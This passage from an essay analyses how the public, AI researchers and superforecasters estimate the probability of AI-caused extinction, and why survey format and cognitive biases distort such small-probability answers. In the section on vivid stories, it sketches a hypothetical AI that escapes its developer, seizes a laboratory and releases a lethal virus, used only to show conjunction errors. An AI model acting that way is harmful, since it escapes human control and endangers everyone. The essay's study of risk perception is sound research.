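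The median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25% for the public and 10% for the researchers. This difference affects comparisons between the groups, because respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years could not answer "never". In that version, the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, yet those given fixed dates put the chance at only 60% by 2100. The researchers' answers were inconsistent in the same direction, with 90% by 2100 for fixed probabilities and 70% for fixed dates. Forecasts for earlier dates were more consistent, and overall Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' median forecasts.

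The public and the researchers agreed on the forecasts but not on policy. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate conscious AI immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. The public favoured a rule that developers should never choose to build it by 41% to 31%, while the researchers opposed the rule by 59% to 17%. The policy answers alone might have wrongly suggested that the public expects conscious AI much sooner than researchers do.

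### When is the public above, level with or below the experts?

The tournament's questions on nuclear war suggest that the gap between public and expert estimates depends at least as much on the experts as on the public. The public's median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 2%, the same as for AI. The nuclear experts' median was 0.5% and the superforecasters' was 0.07%. The public's estimate was therefore four times the experts' for nuclear war, but slightly lower than the experts' for AI. For all threats combined, the public's estimate was 5% and the experts' was 6%.

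The college graduates in the sample may have answered 2% for both dangers because that is the sort of number an educated person gives for something terrible and unlikely. This seems more plausible than that they considered both dangers and found them equally likely. If so, the public matches the AI experts mostly by luck, because AI experts happen to be the specialists whose own estimate is about 2%.

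The public looks much more pessimistic on other questions about the end of humanity. When the institute asked for the year of human extinction, the public's median answer was 2500, according to Williams. The experts' was 6261 and the superforecasters' was 15,000. These dates are hard to reconcile with the percentages. If the risk continued after 2100 at the same rate, the public's 5% would imply a 50% chance of extinction by about 3080, and the experts' 6% would imply the same chance by about 2900. For their answers to be consistent, the public would have to believe that the danger rises after 2100, and the experts would have to believe that it falls.

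The public also expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity will pass that total around 2092, four centuries before the public's date for extinction. Some people may have thought the question was about the number of people alive at one time. Others may have pictured a disaster and written down the year they imagined it happening. The same sample was less pessimistic than the experts when it gave percentages and far more pessimistic when it gave dates.

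So far, the public and experts have given similar estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2050 or 2100, but the public has given lower estimates for smaller disasters that the experts consider likely. The public's estimates are higher than the superforecasters' for extinction and lower for smaller disasters. These results don't explain why American adults gave a median estimate of 15% in June 2023. That poll included people without degrees, took place after ChatGPT's release and showed respondents the experts' statement on extinction, and any of these could have raised the estimates. The cleanest test would be to ask a representative sample of the public the same question as AI researchers in the same month, without showing either group what others had said.

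## Why do people find small probabilities hard to judge and to state?

People can give a wrong survey answer about extinction because they hold a mistaken belief, turn a reasonable belief into the wrong number, or answer without thinking about the question. Suppose that after careful thought a man would put the chance of AI causing extinction at 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). He may instead believe it is 1 in 20 because he saw a frightening film last week. He may believe it is 1 in 1,000 but type "1%" because he isn't good at percentages. Or he may type "50%" to finish the survey and collect his payment. All three mistakes raise the answer, because a probability this close to 0% can rise much further than it can fall.

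Researchers can only measure such mistakes directly when they know the right answer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other subjects, such as causes of death and the sizes of minority groups, and applying it to extinction takes some guesswork.

### Judging rare causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper advertisement, to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The estimates below are geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme answers than ordinary means.

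| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by the group told about vehicle accidents | Estimate by the group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

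People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The group told about vehicle accidents switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. Stroke killed roughly 100,000 times as many people as botulism, but this group estimated that it killed only 28 times as many. Both groups estimated dozens of deaths from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949.

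People's estimates also depended on the figure they heard beforehand. The group that heard the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death, and its estimate for botulism was more than four times the other group's. Extinction surveys that show respondents other people's forecasts, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, may influence their answers in the same way.

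Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of the errors to "availability", an idea from Tversky and Kahneman. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and some causes of death are easier to think of because newspapers report them more. The researchers read a local newspaper for 184 days and found no reports of deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. In a further experiment, people who were told about these biases and instructed to avoid them did no better.

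Later evidence gives little support to the popular idea that dramatic news coverage distorts people's estimates. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave too much attention to dramatic causes of death, but people overestimated these causes relative to undramatic ones only in the American data. The three datasets combined gave moderate evidence against any such difference. The number of cases people could recall among their friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

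This is some reason to doubt that alarming news stories about AI inflate the public's estimates. But the people in these studies could draw on deaths among people they knew, while most respondents asked about extinction have only news, films and other people's opinions. Pachur's result also concerns which causes of death people rank too high, so it doesn't undermine the finding that their estimates for rare causes were far too large.

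### Dread, vivid stories and named causes

Psychologists use "dread" for people's reaction to risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Extinction from AI fits that description closely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotions make people neglect probability. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. When the risk was losing $20 instead, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

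The experimenters told these people the probabilities, so the experiment shows that a frightening outcome can make people care little about its probability, not that it makes them misjudge it. Dread is a good explanation of why someone who gives extinction a 1% chance would be very concerned and want AI development to pause. It explains why someone would say 15% only if people answer the probability question by consulting their feelings. Some may do so, which would fit YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which concern and perceived likelihood nearly matched.

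Vivid detail can mislead too, as the experiment on a Soviet invasion of Poland showed. Imagine that an AI escapes from its developer, gains control of a laboratory, makes a virus, and kills everyone with it. If each of the four steps has a 30% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

A person who judges the story by how well it hangs together may easily answer 10% or 20%.

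One possible remedy is to split the extinction questions into steps, as Vasco Grilo suggested in a comment on a post by the tournament's organisers. He guessed that the estimates would then be much lower. He may be right, but lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. If people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, their combined estimate will be too low. For example, ten steps that should each be 99% likely give a total of 90%, but rating each at 90% gives only 35%. A chain of steps also describes just one route to extinction, so the probabilities of other routes have to be added.

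Splitting a question by *cause* has the opposite effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994 called support theory. On their account, people judge a hypothesis A against an alternative B by the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each, which they called its support, s:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People's estimates of an event's probability depend on how the event is described. Naming its parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the parts more salient, so the probabilities they give the parts usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up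 to 73%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person assigns a support of 19 to survival and 1 to extinction from any cause, so she judges the chance of extinction to be 5%. When asked about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change one at a time, she assigns each a support of 0.5. Each then has a probability of 0.5 / 19.5, or about 2.6%, and the four add up to over 10%, about twice her estimate for extinction from any cause.

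People could therefore give a higher probability when a poll asks only about AI than when they divide a total among several causes. This may partly explain why the June 2023 median for AI alone was three times the 2018 median for all causes. But support theory mainly describes cases where estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. The effect would have to be much stronger for a single part to get three times the estimate for the whole.

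The tournament's public sample showed no obvious sign of the effect. Its median estimates were 2% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 5% for all threats combined, which leaves only 1% for everything else. But medians don't have to add up, and people who answer several such questions together can make their answers consistent. A proper test would randomly assign people to judge either extinction as a whole or each of its causes separately.

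### Turning a belief into a number

Even people with accurate beliefs may state them inaccurately. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, studied this using estimates of population shares, for which official figures exist. In an American poll they cite, people estimated that more than 20% of the population was LGBT, when the true share seemed to be about 3%. Landy and colleagues noticed that people overestimate almost every small group and underestimate almost every large one, whatever the group is, though many commentators blame such errors on prejudice or the media.

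They explain this by hedging. Someone who hardly ever meets a Cambodian American might guess from experience that the group makes up a tiny share of the country. But she knows that her experience is limited and that most of the groups people ask about are larger, so it is sensible for her to guess higher. Their model combines this hedging with the idea that people think about proportions as the logarithm of the odds:

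stated log-odds = g × true log-odds + (1 − g) × prior log-odds

The prior is the value a person would expect before knowing anything about the particular case, and g is the weight she gives to her information about it. She states exactly what she perceives if g is 1, and the prior if g is 0.

If the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so g = 0.5 halves the log-odds of the true value, which is the same as taking the square root of its odds. A true value of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. The square root is about 0.032, which converts back to a probability of 3.1%. The table shows the results for other values and the smaller changes with g = 0.8.

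| Belief | Stated if g = 0.5 | Stated if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 91.3% |

With g = 0.5, two people whose beliefs differ by a factor of 50 (0.1% and 5%) would state numbers that differ by a factor of only six.

Landy and colleagues tested the model on two surveys, one of 11,527 people in 14 countries and one of 38,339 people in 20 European countries. When they assumed that everyone perceived the true shares correctly and then hedged, the typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second. *The psychophysics of society* reports that hedging also accounts for most of the error in individual people's estimates. Other models produce similar curves, and Landy and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the best.

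The model can't establish what respondents to the June 2023 poll believe about extinction, because there is no known true value to use in estimating g. Landy and colleagues could fit the model because they knew the true population shares. With a prior of 50%, a stated 15% implies a belief of 3% if g = 0.5, which happens to match the tournament's AI experts, but 10% if g = 0.8 and 0.3% if g = 0.3. It's also unclear why the prior should be 50%. That is a natural midpoint for shares, since every group has a complement (Asian Americans and everyone else), but people may expect disasters to be much less likely.

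The tournament's results also suggest that hedging doesn't fully explain the differences between the public and experts. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, the public's median was 2% and the nuclear experts' was 0.5%. If the public shared the experts' beliefs but hedged towards 50%, g would have to be about 0.74. The same amount of hedging would turn the AI experts' 3% into about 7%, but the public said 2%. In the 2026 panel, the public gave a smaller AI disaster a 35% chance and the experts gave it 62%. Hedging can't explain that difference either, because it would move 62% closer to 50% but not below it. In both cases, the public probably held different beliefs from the experts.

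Lichtenstein and colleagues found evidence that hedging depends on how well people know the subject. In another experiment, people judged how many times more likely one cause of death was than another. When the true ratio rose tenfold, students' judged ratio rose only about 2.3-fold, while that of members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rose about fivefold. When students compared how often two English words appear in print, their judged ratio rose almost exactly in proportion to the true ratio. People can use very large and very small ratios when they have a lifetime of experience with the subject, but they have no experience of extinction.

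### Stating a probability is different from acting on it

Overestimating small probabilities is easy to confuse with overweighting them, which is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. As *Exaggerated Risk* summarises the theory, people making risky decisions give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Suppose a woman knows that she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000, and she pays $30 for insurance even though her average loss is $10. She would correctly say the probability is 0.1% if asked, but she gives it more weight in her decision than a calculation of average losses would.

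Prospect theory could therefore explain why people who think extinction unlikely still want strict regulation, but it isn't evidence that they would overstate the probability of extinction in a survey. The two effects are easy to confuse because their curves look alike. Landy and colleagues point out that other researchers have used nearly the same equation as theirs to describe preferences and risky choices.

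People sometimes ignore small probabilities when they act, rather than overweighting them. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a laboratory experiment on insurance in which many people bid nothing for cover, apparently because the chance of a loss seemed too small to matter. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked to think about them.

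Pollsters can't find out what people think about extinction without asking, and asking can make the risk seem more serious. This might help explain why the answers split between zeros and large numbers. Some people dismiss the question as they would in daily life, while others start to take the risk seriously as they think about it.

### Telling one small probability from another

Very small probabilities also feel much the same as one another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could judge which chemical plants were safer when told how likely serious accidents were. They found that people needed fairly rich context to do this, in particular comparison scenarios placed on the probability scale, such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

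One explanation is Hsee's concept of evaluability, which holds that some quantities are hard to judge alone but easy to judge side by side. Someone who reads that a plant has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a serious accident each year has little idea whether to find that reassuring, and might react the same way to 1 in 100,000. If they saw both figures together, they could tell that the second risk is ten times as large.

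Polls about extinction usually ask for a probability with nothing to compare it to, though suitable comparisons exist. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million. Morris suggests asking people whether their estimate is higher or lower than a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning. The comparison could pull answers towards itself, as the death counts did in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Surveys could check for this by giving different people different comparisons.

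Trained forecasters may not do much better with very small numbers. Morris leaves open whether they can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, which is a thousand times smaller. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves on such questions, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Karger and colleagues had proposed using simulated worlds for training, so that people could practise judging probabilities below 1% before they forecast extinction.

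In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent argued that the errors are probably mostly overestimates. People rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they may use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely, and few would make the opposite mistake. If he is right, even a median could be too high, because a whole group would use the same round number for "practically never".

### Numeracy

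Some people know a small probability but cannot convert it into a percentage. In American studies by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, about a quarter of people or fewer could convert 1 in 1,000 into 0.1%. When asked for a percentage, someone who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but types "1" overstates their belief tenfold. Someone who types the decimal form, "0.001", understates it a hundredfold. These errors don't cancel out in an average. If everyone in a group believes 0.1%, but half type "1" and half type "0.001", the mean is about 0.5%, five times what they believe.

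Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament scored higher on numeracy tests. They also scored higher on intelligence tests and knew more about politics, so it isn't clear how much numeracy itself contributed. Most of the tournament's questions, such as who would become president of Russia, called for much larger probabilities than those discussed here. Forecasters used only 22 to 30 different probability values over a year, on average, and in the first year studied, most of them rarely used values other than multiples of 5%.

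The tournament's scoring rule gave forecasters little reason to be precise near zero. It adds up the squared errors for each outcome, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000002 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% is therefore ten times too high, but their expected score is barely worse.

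### Careless answers

Some respondents don't try to estimate the probability, because they just want the payment, find the question tedious, or think it's funny to claim that doom is certain. Most surveys include a few such people. In 2013, for example, 4% of Americans told Public Policy Polling that they believed lizard people control society, and some of them probably didn't mean it.

A few careless answers can completely change the mean when the sincere ones are small. Suppose 95% of people say 0.1%, and the other 5% pick a number at random between 0% and 100%. The careless group averages 50%, so the overall mean is

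0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

Suppose 95% of survey respondents sincerely answer 0.1% and the other 5% carelessly give random answers that average 50%. The mean would be about 2.6%, which is 26 times the sincere answer, and almost all of it would come from the careless respondents. Even if only 1% were careless, the mean would be 0.6%, six times the sincere answer. The median would be 0.1% in both cases. If the sincere answer were 40%, the 5% of random answers would raise the mean only to 40.5%.

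The 5% is realistic, since Lichtenstein and colleagues dropped 4 of their 74 respondents from the analysis. Three of those four had given death counts that added up to more than 50 million a year, about 14 times the official total for the same causes. They may have been careless or very bad at the task, but either way their answers would have badly distorted the averages.

Careless answers can't explain the June 2023 results, though. If every sincere respondent had believed 0.1%, about 59% of the sample left after the attention checks would have had to answer at random to produce a median of 15%. Random answers are a more serious problem for claims about small minorities, such as the 6% of the 2018 sample who put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 50% or more. Half of random answers fall in that range, so random answers from 12% of the sample would account for the whole group, and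 random answers from 4% would account for a third of it.

Not all careless answers are random. Someone in a hurry may type 0 every time, which lowers the mean. Others type 50 and are hard to tell apart from people who mean "fifty-fifty". Asking the same question again later in the survey would identify many of the people who answer at random, but not those who always type the same number.

### Noisy answers and the true risk

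Two of these problems have shown up in questions about extinction. AI researchers gave higher answers when the question named a cause, and the tournament's public sample gave far lower numbers in a different response format. The other problems are extrapolated from studies of other subjects. Availability and the flattening of large ratios were found in studies of causes of death, hedging in studies of population shares, and insensitivity to small differences in studies of chemical accidents. People are probably no better at judging extinction, since they have less experience of it than of any of these subjects.

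It is circular to argue, as sceptics about AI risk sometimes do, that the real probability must be much lower than the public's 15% because studies show that people overestimate small probabilities. The argument assumes that this probability is small, which is the point in dispute. The same studies found that people underestimate large quantities. For example, they put deaths from stroke at a twentieth of the true number or less. Nobody would have known which way they were wrong without death records, and there are no such records for extinction from AI.

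The public's estimates are weak evidence about whether the risk is high or low. If Americans would have given a median of around 15% whether the true chance was 0.1% or 20%, the fact that they did so is little help in deciding which is right.

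## How much does the response format change the answer?

The tournament's public sample gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people again using a different response format, their median was 1 in 30 million.

In the original survey, 912 college graduates were asked for percentages. In the follow-up, the institute first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

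| Extinction by 2100 from | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by a little under six orders of magnitude. The 1 in 30 million figure is for extinction caused by AI alone, though some online accounts give it as the estimate for all causes. The follow-up also produced much lower estimates of a global catastrophe.

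With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. The effect of the response format is also far larger than any difference between the groups. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, and anyone comparing that with the public's 1-in-X answer would conclude that the experts rated extinction 900,000 times as likely.

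AI's share of the total hardly changed, though. The public's median for AI was 40% of its median for all causes in the percentage format and 50% in the other. People may have a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other threats, but not of how likely extinction is.

The lower figures are not necessarily accurate. The public's 1-in-X answer for extinction from all causes combined was 1 in 15 million. Ord's estimate for asteroids alone is about 1 in a million, 15 times as high. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate must think the public's answer is too low, whatever they believe about AI.

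### How many people changed their answers?

A median can fall 750,000-fold without most people changing their answers much. The 2018 survey also had a median of 5% for extinction from all causes, over 100 years, and between 32% and 37% of its participants answered 1% or less. If the tournament's sample was similar, and everyone who had answered 1% or less answered 1 in 15 million or lower in the follow-up, another 13% to 18% of the sample would still have had to make the large drop from above 1% to that range. Because the institute asked the same people twice, the changes in each person's answer would be more informative than the two medians.

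Some people may also have meant both times that extinction is very unlikely. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger remembered it, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. The median in the June 2023 poll of American adults was also 15%, and some of them may likewise have thought of it as a reassuring answer.

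### Was it the format or the examples?

The follow-up survey replaced percentages with the 1-in-X format and added the list of examples, and either change could have lowered the answers. Everyone had also already answered in percentages, and people asked the same question again, next to a list of very rare events, may take this as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the example events or the odds format mattered more. One thought a list with many rare events would have the larger effect. Another expected a big drop in estimates even with very few examples, because people see odds such as "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of extinction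 risk and "1 in a thousand" felt like a high one, although they are equal.

An experiment would separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to answer either in percentages or as 1 in X, and either with or without the rare examples. The existing results roughly cover two of these four combinations, with an answer of 1 in 50 for percentages without examples and 1 in 30 million for the 1 in X format with examples. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the other two, with every answer converted to 1 in X.

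| Explanation | Percentages with rare examples | 1 in X without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the format matters | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
| Only the examples matter | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 |
| Each has an equal effect | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| Neither matters without the other | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

The last row describes a real possibility. Someone who reads that lightning has a 0.0003% chance of killing them may learn little from that number, so examples of rare events might only help if the format makes their probabilities easy to read.

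One of the readers proposed a smaller version of this test. One group would see rare events as percentages, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This test could also distinguish between the four explanations, but the common events might raise the answers. Adding groups that see no examples would make the results easier to interpret.

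Two results suggest that the examples were at least partly responsible for the low answers. The institute repeated the follow-up without the rarest events on the list, and Karger said that several people then chose the lowest probability still on offer. One of Spencer Greenberg's 2017 samples also chose from a list of answers, and its median was 1 in 10 million. But another sample given the same question had a median of 1%, so offering very small answers doesn't reliably produce a very small median.

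People who always choose the rarest event on the list are ranking extinction below everything else on it, but we can't tell from their answers how far below. If the list had ended with a 1-in-a-billion event, some of them would presumably have chosen that. Karger wasn't sure how to treat these people, who might be badly miscalibrated or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

### What each format makes easy to say

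Whole-number percentages are evenly spaced, so most of them describe fairly likely events. In the 1-in-X format, whole-number values of X are concentrated at low probabilities. The table counts the answers available in each range, endpoints included.

| Probability | Whole percentages | Whole-number values of X |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 91 | 10 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 | 901 |
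| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0 | 9,001 |

Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance can't express that in whole percentages. They must enter either 0, which appears to rule extinction out, or 1, which overstates their estimate a hundredfold. The 1-in-X format is imprecise for high probabilities instead. Someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely must choose between 1 in 1, which is certainty, and 1 in 2, which is 50%. The format also has no option for zero, so someone who considers extinction impossible has to invent a very large number.

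This floor can't fully explain the institute's results. The original survey allowed decimals, and about half the sample gave 0.001% or less for extinction from AI by 2030. If people had only been rounding tiny probabilities to the nearest whole percent, they would have typed 0 or 1, but at least half of them gave 2% or more for 2100. Those people seem to have thought about the probability differently in the two formats.

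Mistakes also have different effects in each format. With percentages, they mostly push low probabilities up. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as part of an end-of-scale effect, in which estimates near either end usually err towards 50%. In the 1-in-X format, mistakes can just as easily push low probabilities down. A person who means 1 in 10,000 may accidentally add a zero, which makes the answer ten times too low, or leave one out, which makes it ten times too high.

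Careless answers also make the public look more worried in the percentage format and less worried in the "1 in X" format. Random percentages raise the mean, while a random whole number between 1 and a million, entered as X, gives a probability below 1 in 500,000 half the time.

### Would experts shift too?

When Karger described the experiment in 2024, the institute had not given the 1-in-X version to experts or superforecasters, though he said it might do so later. If their answers also depend on the format, many widely quoted estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than they seem.

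A critic commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that people often cite a median of about 2% among AI experts as a reason to take the risk seriously, but that with a different question the figure might have been 1 in 50,000. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, replied that he and his colleagues had been surprised by the size of the effect in the public survey but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants. He said that most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, so the format would influence them less, and that superforecasters regularly work with probabilities, so they should be less confused by a change from percentages to odds.

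The critic accepted both points but said they didn't settle much, because an effect far smaller than six orders of magnitude can still be huge. In his hypothetical example, experts' estimates fall by four orders of magnitude, from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and superforecasters' fall by three, from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, so even the tournament's best-known result would depend on the format.

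The employee's argument is convincing for people with a settled estimate. An expert who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 10% will almost certainly write "1 in 10". The argument is weaker for ordinary AI researchers, many of whom probably hadn't put a number on extinction before a survey asked them to. Wording affected their answers in the AI Impacts surveys, where the median estimate doubled when the question mentioned humans failing to control AI. That is a much smaller effect than a factor of 600,000, but both versions of the question asked for a percentage, so the comparison doesn't show how researchers would respond to a new format.

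Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030, so they clearly don't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer. This is some evidence that the response format affects them less. But the public also gave a very low median for 2030, and its estimates for 2100 still fell dramatically in the follow-up, so being willing to use small numbers doesn't protect people from the effect.

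AI Impacts could easily test whether asking for a 1-in-X chance instead of a percentage lowers researchers' estimates. It already assigns its respondents different wordings at random, and each of the two less common wordings in 2023 had more than 650 answers. That many answers to a 1-in-X version would be more than enough to detect a tenfold drop in the median. Such a drop would show that researchers' percentages don't reflect firm beliefs about the size of the risk, though it wouldn't prove that the lower estimate was right.

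### Better ways to ask

A visual scale is one of the better-tested alternatives to a blank box. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank box with a plain line from 0% to 100% and with the same line plus a magnifier that appeared after people clicked on it. Fewer people answered 0%, 50% or 100% on either scale than in the box, and the difference was larger among people who were poor with numbers. Answers in all three formats correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes, and where the formats differed, the scales seemed to do slightly better. People preferred the plain line, whether or not they were good with numbers.

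This is good evidence that a scale can reduce answers of 50% that mean "I don't know", but much weaker evidence that it would produce accurate estimates of extinction. The correlations show that people who gave higher answers tended to differ in their health from people who gave lower ones, which could be true even if every answer were ten times too high. A plain line also leaves almost no space for small probabilities. On a 20-centimetre line, everything below 1% falls within the first two millimetres.

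A logarithmic scale solves the problem of space by giving each factor of ten the same length. On a line running from certainty down to 1 in 100 million, the middle is 1 in 10,000. People with no idea may still click on the middle, which would make them look like confident sceptics instead of people who think extinction has a 50% chance. Moving the lower end to 1 in a trillion would change the middle to 1 in a million. The designer's choice of endpoints could therefore affect the results in the same way as the institute's choice of examples.

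In a comment on Morris's post about the institute's plans, Stan Pinsent suggested a two-stage version. Respondents would first choose a range that spans a factor of ten, such as 1% to 10%, and then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know anything about lightning, and they would think about the order of magnitude first. But the list of ranges could still influence their answers, so the survey would need to vary where the list ends.

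Comparisons with familiar events can make an estimate more accurate, and they don't always lower it. In an interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning is around 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of less than 1.5. This is only one person's answer to one question, and Karger stressed that he didn't know whether comparisons help on average.

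Rodriguez could also use her knowledge that allergies to stings are fairly common to decide whether her estimate should be above or below the figure for lightning. This is much harder for extinction from AI. Mellers and colleagues point out that many of the risks that matter are unique, with no similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. A respondent may understand how rare fatal lightning is and still have no good way to decide whether extinction is more or less likely. The lightning figure also describes the death of one person, while extinction would kill everyone, and it isn't obvious that people can easily compare the two.

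Splitting the question can help people notice what they are being asked to imagine. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only below 5,000 people, which would require the deaths of about 99.99994% of the population. Vasco Grilo, in another comment on Morris's post, guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. He proposed asking about several levels of survival between 90% of the population and 5,000 people. This would show whether estimates fall as the disaster gets worse, as they should. The estimates could still be inaccurate, and splitting a route to extinction into steps can push the final number too low.

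The more modest purpose of asking everyone in two formats is to find out who has a stable estimate. If a person types 2% and later writes 1 in 50, their number probably means something to them. If they instead write 1 in 30 million, researchers could show them both answers, explain that one is 600,000 times the other, and ask which is closer to what they think. Pinsent proposed a similar check for related questions. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological threats and 0.8% for natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either answer. People may pick a number just to remove the contradiction, but their choices would still be more informative than two incompatible medians.

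Analysts could instead correct the answers afterwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that training people to be better calibrated has proved difficult, which makes a statistical correction attractive. But analysts normally estimate the size of the correction from forecasts whose outcomes are known. For extinction, they would have to use a correction estimated from forecasts on other subjects, and the institute's results suggest that the right correction for percentages would be very wrong for 1-in-X answers.

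The best way to choose among these methods is to test them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment of this kind led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, but he didn't yet know whether later results would confirm this. Karger expects examples from across the whole range of probabilities to help, because most people rarely deal with chances as small as 1 in 10,000.

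A format that works for questions about lightning deaths may not work for questions about extinction, so Karger suggests moving gradually towards harder questions. For example, researchers could ask for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. People can still start from a historical rate, but they have to judge how technology might change it.

The institute still asks about AI, and one of the researchers who run its expert panel, LEAP, wrote in late 2025 that the surveys were including tests of how framing affects the answers. Format probably matters much less for some of the panel's questions than for others. The public's 35% for an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is roughly "1 in 3", which is easy to say in either format. The experts' 0.08% for a global catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress is 1 in 1,250, and the format could matter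 a great deal for a probability that small. Pollsters who ask about such small risks could give each format to a random half of their sample and publish both medians.

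## Whose estimates deserve more weight?

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's short-run questions that now have answers, and the public sample did much worse. That is a reason to trust the first two groups more on similar questions. But participants' short-run accuracy had no clear connection with how much risk they saw by 2100, so it doesn't show whom to trust about extinction.

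### How many forecasts it takes to check 1 in 1,000

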